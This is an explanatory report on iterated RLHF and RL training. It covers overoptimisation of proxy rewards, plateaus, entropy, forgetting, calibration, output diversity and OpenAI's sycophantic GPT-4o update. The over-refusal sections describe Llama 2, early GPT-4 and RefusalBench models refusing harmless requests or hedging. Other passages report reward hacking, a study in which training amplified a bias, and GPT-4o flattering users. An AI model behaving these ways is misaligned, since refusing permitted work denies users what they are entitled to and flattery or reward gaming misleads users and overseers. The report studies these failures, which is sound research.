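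In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model each round kept positive gold scores even past that point. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank and, for most methods, leveled off after about three rounds.

The team also compared several ways of passing information from one round to the next. For the preference data, it trained reward models on all the comparisons gathered so far, on only the latest 1,000, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds. Using all the data was clearly best, and it was already ahead in the second round. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did not match it. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, however, taking either the average or the lowest of the scores came close by the fourth round.

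The choice of starting policy mattered even more, and restarting from the SFT model was the safest option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampling of preference data but restarted from SFT improved every time. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Average scores then improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

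These results fit poorly with the k-round formula, because distances can add up only if each round continues from the last, and that arrangement worked worst. But they are not a fair test of the formula's peak, which assumes that each round stops before the policy is overoptimised. Every round here ran for a fixed number of steps, so later rounds started from an overoptimised policy.

Restarting also helps explain the plateau, because each round repeats the same optimisation from the same SFT model and only the reward model changes. Once the reward model ranks the policy's answers almost as the gold model does, another round has little left to correct. The policy might still improve if training continued from a good checkpoint, but restarting rules that out. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

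In theory, the loop could settle on a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged. The known conditions for quick convergence require that a small change in the reward model change the policy's answers only slightly. PPO does not generally meet that requirement, so quick convergence is not guaranteed.

Results from a 410-million-parameter model may not carry over to a chat model like Llama 2, whose largest version is about 170 times bigger. Wolf and colleagues defended using a model this small partly by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the curve, but later evidence on that point is mixed. Wolf and colleagues' gold model also applies one fixed standard, whereas human labels get noisier as answers improve.

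The advice to pool comparisons and restart is the most transferable result, since Anthropic and Meta did both with much larger models. The figure of three rounds is much less transferable, because a round in this experiment had 1,000 labels, while Meta's last weekly batch for Llama 2 had almost 250,000.

### Gains that continued for longer

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports human judgements for every round, and the rounds used no new preference data. Before each round of PPO, the researchers adjusted the reward model with MetaRM. This technique first trains the reward model to give clearly different scores to the current policy's answers, which need no labels, then corrects it with the original labelled pairs. The table shows how often human raters preferred each round's model to the SFT model, counting ties as not preferred.

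| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

In dialogue, the second round added 21 and 15 points, the third added 4 and 9, and the fourth lowered both scores by 4. Summaries gained the most in the fourth round, so returns don't always shrink steadily. The table has no margins of error, so any single drop could be noise, but both the human raters and GPT-4 judged the last round worse on all three tasks.

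Part of the slowdown comes from how the models were compared. By the third round of helpful dialogue, the SFT model won only 2% of the comparisons, so a better model could improve its result only by turning ties into wins. A weak, fixed opponent can hide later gains in this way, but it can't explain a fall in the results. In the fourth round, the reward kept rising while the text at first became less fluent by a standard statistical measure, which the researchers took as a sign that the reward was no longer fully reliable. *MetaRM* (2024), a paper on the same technique, also singles out the first two rounds for notable improvement.

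ByteDance's consistent improvement over four rounds of Seed1.5-VL looks more encouraging, but each round also used harder prompts and more SFT examples. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds that included DPO. This shows that Meta thought the later rounds were worthwhile, but a measured gain for each round would be stronger evidence.

Further rounds can also add less when a task leaves little room for improvement. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained models to negotiate over four rounds, with a reward only at the end of each conversation. Results improved across several rounds in most settings. Once the models were reaching agreement nearly every time, they could improve only by getting better deals, and results levelled off or fell slightly.

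Later rounds can still be useful when the headline score stops rising. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds of RLHF on preference data that favoured an unwanted bias. For each new round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers pooled these rankings with the earlier data and restarted training from the initial model. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. The fifth round also reversed some of the improvement in win rate, so anyone looking only at win rates would have considered it wasted.

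### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

With a verifiable reward, the check stays the same throughout, so researchers can keep training on the same problems and see what repetition adds by itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them involved a model with 8 billion parameters, which went through a set of about 53,000 maths problems repeatedly. The team held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress and found that the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

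score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing power that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2, which gives these results:

| Computing power used | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
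|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | – |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 × C_mid | 98.5% | 4 points |

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its extrapolation closely matched the scores up to 100,000.

The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and training method. In early tests, the researchers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer. Larger batches also raised it, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although the longer limit slowed early progress. A developer whose scores have flattened may therefore have reached the limit of the training recipe rather than of the model.

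These improvements are not additive. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely changed, and most reversals mainly made training less efficient. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences smaller than that mean little. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, held-out scores kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

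A plateau may not always be near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler "log-linear" one, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same amount. Like the k-round formula at a fixed distance, the log-linear curve has diminishing returns but no ceiling. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, and both curves fitted the results almost perfectly. The predictions separated only when the team extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power.

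A run trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear curve. Another, trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks, flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Adding a second kind of task therefore didn't prevent a plateau, though two runs are too few to say whether it caused one. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the log-linear curve must bend eventually, but a good fit halfway through a run doesn't show when.

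### Does a policy run out of entropy?

One explanation for these ceilings is that the policy stops trying new things. Entropy measures how uncertain it is about its next token, and an entropy of zero means that it always writes the same one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that, in runs with no measures to preserve entropy, performance R and entropy H followed a simple relationship:

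R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the results. When H reaches zero, e^H equals 1 and performance reaches its ceiling of b − a.

Suppose a is 20 percentage points and entropy starts at 1 nat. Reducing entropy to 0.5 nats raises accuracy by 20 × (2.72 − 1.65), or about 21 points. Reducing it from 0.5 to zero adds only about 13 more. A 2025 blog post of the same title, which summarises the paper, reports that after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

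If training makes gains by using up entropy, preserving entropy should allow further gains. Cui and colleagues tried this by restraining the small share of updates that reduce entropy most. They compared their methods with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Their better method raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for users of the verl training software.

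A later study weakens the idea that a model's remaining entropy shows how much more it can improve. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and found that entropy did not predict which of the trained models would be most accurate. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. On questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the wrong attempts usually had higher entropy. Some of the lost uncertainty was therefore about bad solutions, and losing it did no harm.

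The two findings can both be right, because Cui and colleagues describe how entropy and performance change together within runs that do nothing to preserve entropy, while Yu and colleagues compare algorithms that manage entropy differently. Yu and colleagues used only one seed per setting, so their ranking of the algorithms is uncertain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that maths performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large, since a very random policy seldom produces attempts worth learning from.

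Cheng and colleagues looked at whole strategies instead of single tokens. They had their model answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after reinforcement learning on maths. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But training did more than remove options, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts.

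### Repeating a round or changing it

Most published rounds change several things at once. Wolf and colleagues pooled comparisons across rounds, so their reward model had 1,000 in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so some of the early improvement may have come simply from having enough data.

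More data can't be the whole explanation, because reward models that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also produced much better policies than in the first round. There were no more of these comparisons than in the first round, but they came from a newer policy. To separate the two effects fully, the team would also have needed to run a single round with 4,000 comparisons, all between the SFT model's answers.

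Without new tasks, each further round of reinforcement learning also gives the model less to learn from. Khatri and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times and rewarded answers relative to the average for that problem. If all 16 attempts are correct, they all score exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from them. This almost never happens with a problem the model solves half the time, but it happens about 19% of the time (0.9^16) at a success rate of 90%, and 85% of the time at 99%. The researchers found that permanently dropping problems with a success rate of 90% or more raised the ceiling on performance. Dropping them saves computing power, but only new, harder problems can replace them.

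The same thing happens when every attempt fails. One of the 7-billion-parameter models trained by Yu and colleagues fell from 60.8% on MATH500 to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt was marked wrong, most updates contained no signal that could help it recover, so more of the same training was useless. It would have been sensible to return to an earlier checkpoint.

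Rounds based on preferences have a related problem, because better answers are harder to rank, as Anthropic's results showed. Less reliable reward models would worsen the coefficients in the k-round formula, so gains could shrink even if distances do add up. The coefficients also depend on the policy itself. As *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes, the policy's answers shape the next reward model, which shapes the next policy, so a policy whose answers have become too alike can hold back later rounds.

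Extra computing power helps most when something else changes too. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. That figure excludes the computing power used to pre-train the larger model, so switching models may not save any overall. But the smaller model was approaching its performance ceiling, and no number of further passes through the same problems would have brought it level with the larger one.

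## Which other qualities decline as the reward rises?

A reward measures only part of what people want from a chat model. As the reward rises, the model may lose knowledge, refuse more harmless requests, become overconfident or start giving everyone the same answer. Llama 2-Chat's decline in rhyming was a minor example, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is a more serious one. Nearly all the measurements compare a model before and after a stage of training, such as SFT or DPO, so they are better evidence about the effects of different kinds of training than about the effects of successive rounds.

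### Knowledge and skills

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of a model that lost skills during tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 with SFT and then PPO. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But PPO also made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), picking the sensible end to a description (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", an existing term for the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended.

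The reward model had learned from replies to customers' prompts, so a policy could get worse at translation without losing any reward. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep some pre-training going during PPO, by adding a third term to the usual objective:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) + γ × (average log-probability of pre-training text)

The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary documents, as in pre-training, and γ sets its weight. Adding the term reduced the declines in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on annotators' preferences. Scores on DROP, one version of SQuAD and translation were still below GPT-3's.

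A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, even with GPT-3 as the reference model. This is probably because the penalty applies to the policy's replies to customers' prompts, so it limits the changes that raise the reward but does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use.

A year later, the alignment tax seemed to have disappeared. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as gains.

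Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after tuning, but loses ten correct answers and gains ten others. Some of the ten lost answers will have been lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, its 20 wrong answers imply a third as many lucky guesses, or about 6.7. Harmon and colleagues multiply that by the 20% error rate after tuning, so they would attribute 1.3 of the losses to luck and count 8.7 as forgetting. This probably understates luck. If the model has to guess at the same 6.7 questions again, it will miss three-quarters of them, so luck could account for five of the ten losses.

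The team applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning brought clear gains in maths but caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason brought larger gains in maths and logic with similar forgetting. In both cases, larger models forgot less. Giving an already tuned model a lot of further reasoning training had mixed results, which no single factor explained. Merging the weights of different models, a common remedy, did not reliably help.

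A wrong answer after tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Some models specialised in code answered a question about the US president and then continued with lines of code, which made the answer hard to extract. The gains are ambiguous too, since a tuned model may simply be better at using what it already knew.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports this result and links it to training on the model's own answers, which requires more local changes to the weights. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods, but they compared finished public models, whose training data also differed.

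Tuned models do better on some kinds of recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat their base models on questions that require working through structured knowledge step by step. This is compatible with a loss on isolated facts, which don't require such steps to recall.

Tuning also makes models worse at predicting how people behave, a skill that developers rarely test. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the base model matched human behaviour better than its tuned version in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The base models improved over those generations, so the growing gap does not mean that later tuned models were worse than earlier ones. Nobody rewards a chat model for answering a survey like a typical respondent,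 so this loss may matter little to most users, but it matters to researchers who use chat models to simulate people.

The alignment tax persists in recent models, though it is smaller than InstructGPT's results might suggest and mostly affects knowledge that the training tasks don't use. This evidence comes from open models. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the latest GPT, Claude or Gemini models because their developers don't release the base versions.

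### Willingness to answer

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. Meta measured this for Llama 2 by keeping the helpfulness data fixed and adding safety data in steps. Wrongful refusals stayed at or below 0.05% on ordinary requests, but rose from 15% to 27% on a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. The average helpfulness score barely changed, so a team that watched only that score would have missed the increase.

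A model can easily get a high safety score by refusing. Meta's combined reward also left out helpfulness whenever a prompt was tagged "unsafe", so PPO would have pushed the model towards refusing even if the tag was wrong.

OpenAI found similar behaviour in early versions of GPT-4 and suggested that underspecified labelling instructions could be a cause. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, one early version replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". To correct this, OpenAI gave GPT-4 written rules for sorting answers into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive one, disallowed content or a safe answer. During RLHF, the model being trained earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. The finished model listed some places to buy cigarettes and warned about smoking.

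OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive topics, such as medical advice, 29% more often. A model can therefore refuse more in one area without refusing more everywhere, provided the reward also covers harmless requests.

Excessive hedging is a milder form of the same fault. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to reward humility had led annotators to tend to prefer hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

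Excessive refusal still occurs in 2026, at least in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave two Anthropic models 12 benign research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of a larger set that also included riskier prompts, so their low rates aren't necessarily good.

These figures aren't comparable to Llama 2's 27%, because the prompts are quite different and developers are unusually cautious about biology. Twelve prompts is also a very small sample, and asking each one five times gives less information than asking 60 different ones. The framing of the prompts also made a large difference. Under one alternative framing, Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. Outside testers cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's tuning or from a separate safety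 filter.

Developers can move the refusal rate in either direction from one release to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. Its prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the newer GPT and Claude models may have answered some that they should have refused.

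### Calibration

A well-calibrated model gets about 70% of its 70%-confident answers right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

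The table gives an invented example with 100 questions.

| Version | Confidence | Questions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points | 0 |
| Before tuning | 90% | 50 | 44 (88%) | 2 points | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| After tuning | 70% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| After tuning | 99% | 80 | 64 (80%) | 19 points | 0.8 × 19 = 15.2 |

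Accuracy rises from 74% to 76%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 1 to about 17 points. A user of the old version could tell which half of its answers to check. The new version gives 16 of its 24 wrong answers with 99% confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out a weakness in ECE. A model that claimed 76% confidence in every answer would have a perfect ECE of zero here, although its confidence would not help identify the mistakes. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

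Reward training can damage calibration even if the reward is completely accurate. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Pre-training loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. But a model that answers in those proportions is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 70% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

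*GPT-4 Technical Report* measured this early on at a large scale. The probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages in a smaller model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with SFT alone were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the explanation above, since SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

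In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six newer models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat format, the markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without chat format | ECE, tuned with chat format |
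|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Tuning accounts for 13.1 points of the average rise in expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format for another 2.7. In each family, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after tuning, though even the best had almost twice its original calibration error.

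The researchers then showed each tuned model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's message or in the assistant's own turn, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. They tried all four options for each question, so this happened even with answers the model might never have chosen. Moving an answer into the user's message reduces the overconfidence without retraining, but not to the level of the base model.

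In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees extra material, such as a worked solution. This material gives the teacher good reason to be certain, but the student learns to copy that certainty even though it has to answer without the material. The result may not carry over to multi-teacher distillation, which developers now use to combine skills, because the specialist teachers know more than the student but don't normally see the answer.

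In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, distillation raised the model's stated confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap between the two shrank. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B began with 90% confidence and 31% accuracy. One kind of distillation took it to 97% confidence and 49% accuracy, which narrowed the gap from 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their figures don't support this if overconfidence means the gap between confidence and accuracy.

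Confidence can still become less useful while the gap shrinks. On tasks that used software tools, the same model gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one 40% of the time before distillation, but only 8.5% of the time afterward, because it claimed nearly 100% confidence in everything. But this measure improved in two of the four comparisons.

The team also reduced the damage without lowering accuracy. They had the student attempt each question several times and replaced the confidence stated in the training examples with its actual success rate. On the science questions, accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 49.1% for ordinary distillation, and ECE fell from 48.6 points to 26.6. Two earlier methods that added a penalty for poor calibration to the reward did lower accuracy, reaching 66% and 62% on science questions where ordinary reinforcement learning reached 75%. Developers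 can therefore lose calibration because they don't train for it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that most don't report it.

### Output diversity

If asked for a short story 16 times, a base model will write quite different stories, while a tuned model may write much the same one each time. The reward is no higher for a model that can also produce a second good answer, so tuning pushes the model towards a single one. A similar pressure damages calibration.

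The KL penalty reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Under the usual RLHF objective, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.005, the value Meta used for its largest Llama 2 model, if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the gap is 0.05, the factor is about 22,000. Real training moves toward this ideal policy but stops well short of it.

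To find out where diversity disappears, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, as well as the data. The researchers compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model:

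- **Think** models reason before answering. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They started from the Think model after its SFT, then had their own SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

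Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. The main measure of diversity converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then takes the average distance between pairs of answers. It excludes the Think models' reasoning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

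| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Single stage | 93% |

The two main lines ended with nearly the same diversity, but it changed differently during training. Almost all of Think's loss occurred in SFT. Instruct's −38 is measured from the base model, but its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already fallen to 38% of base diversity. Instruct's SFT raised diversity to 62%, and DPO then removed much of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since examples from only two teachers cover a narrow range. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two lines also had different starting points and formats.

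The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On the story prompts, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all the tasks, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 clearly different ones, and 16 from a finished model to about 1.8. Think's diversity fell most, by 78%, on the questions about contested values. Making the Think models answer without reasoning reduced their accuracy but did not restore the diversity.

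### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Some of this lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives six different wrong answers to a sum and the tuned model always gives the right one, the loss of diversity does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. A fall among the correct answers shows that the model's range of good answers has narrowed, and the rest of the overall fall comes from removing errors.

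For example, suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.08 among the correct ones. The falls are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and 40% comes from removing errors. The actual shares varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
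| Maths (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Simple programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

These shares are approximate. The second measure only covers prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice. A weaker model will do so mainly on easier prompts, where correct answers may be more alike. On code, the measure of meaning may also miss differences in how programs work. When the team directly compared the structure of correct programs, Think's programs were noticeably more uniform.

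Narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On school maths problems, this voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% on a single attempt to about 80%, a gain of 24 points. Think gained only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly identical, but it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, so it remained more accurate than the base model.

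The same caution applies to the 93% of diversity that RL-Zero retained. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their stories were no better than the base model's in pairwise comparisons, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because training had changed it less. No checkpoint in the study was both as varied as the base model and as good as the finished models.

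### Can a model be too varied?

The base model's variety isn't necessarily right, though all of these results treat it as the standard. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead. It measures the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split evenly between yes and no on a survey question, two of their answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model says yes 80% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.68. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives 1.36, and a ratio above one means the model is too uniform. If people split 90 to 10 and the model splits evenly, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.82, or 0.61, and the model is too varied.

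They tested four instruction-tuned models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large social surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the comparison was with human solutions and used similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were too high and others too low. SFT on enough human answers moved the ratios closer to one, whether they started above or below it.

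Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 0.1. So a model that closely learns the human distribution must also have about the same diversity.

This challenges the idea that SFT always narrows a model, but it fits the Olmo 3 results quite well. SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples, which was low when two models wrote them all and higher when they came from many sources. The objection applies less to DPO and RLHF, whose objectives favour a narrower set of answers however much data there is. Matching a single survey is also easier than giving a general-purpose assistant the right variety on every kind of request.

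In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. The models' errors on unfamiliar distributions typically fell to between a quarter and a half of their previous size. The training also increased variety on requests such as naming a random city, where the number of likely first words or word-pieces rose by a factor of 10 to 100. However, some models got worse at arithmetic reasoning, so restoring variety can weaken other abilities.

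### Do the losses build up from round to round?

None of these studies follows one chat model through successive rounds of RLHF and checks for the same declines after each round. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are different stages of a single pass. The releases in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* are successive, but a new release may also have a new base model and new safety rules, so tuning may not have caused the change.

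The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes experiments in which training a model on one task after another eroded its general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. In one of them, forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, whereas Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. The difference may come from the training, since developers usually mix many tasks together instead of teaching them one at a time.

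*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tracks declines in performance after each training task. Training a Qwen3 model on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on school maths problems by 32.5 points in a single step, to 44.1%. When the researchers chose training examples with moderate gradients, roughly those that called for neither very small nor very large changes to the weights, the model finished at 61.8%, 8.1 points below its peak. The drop was sudden and depended on what the step taught, so we can't assume that each round does the same amount of damage.

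Whether losses accumulate should also depend on what each round carries over from the last. If each round continues from the previous round's weights, any damage to a skill remains until something repairs it. Anthropic and Meta mostly restarted from an earlier model, which discards damage to the weights, but a loss can still pass to the next version through the training examples, as probably happened with Llama 2's rhymes. Later training can also reverse a loss without a restart. For example, the second SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%.

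## How did a flattering version of GPT-4o pass its checks?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the plan "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

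### Several improvements at once

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in a single model and evaluates that model. Training consists of SFT followed by reinforcement learning with several rewards. The rewards measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

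The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The main reward gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two added rewards, one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

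| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% main, 20% thumbs | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 80% main, 20% other added reward | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% main, 20% for each added reward | 0.64 | 0.72 |

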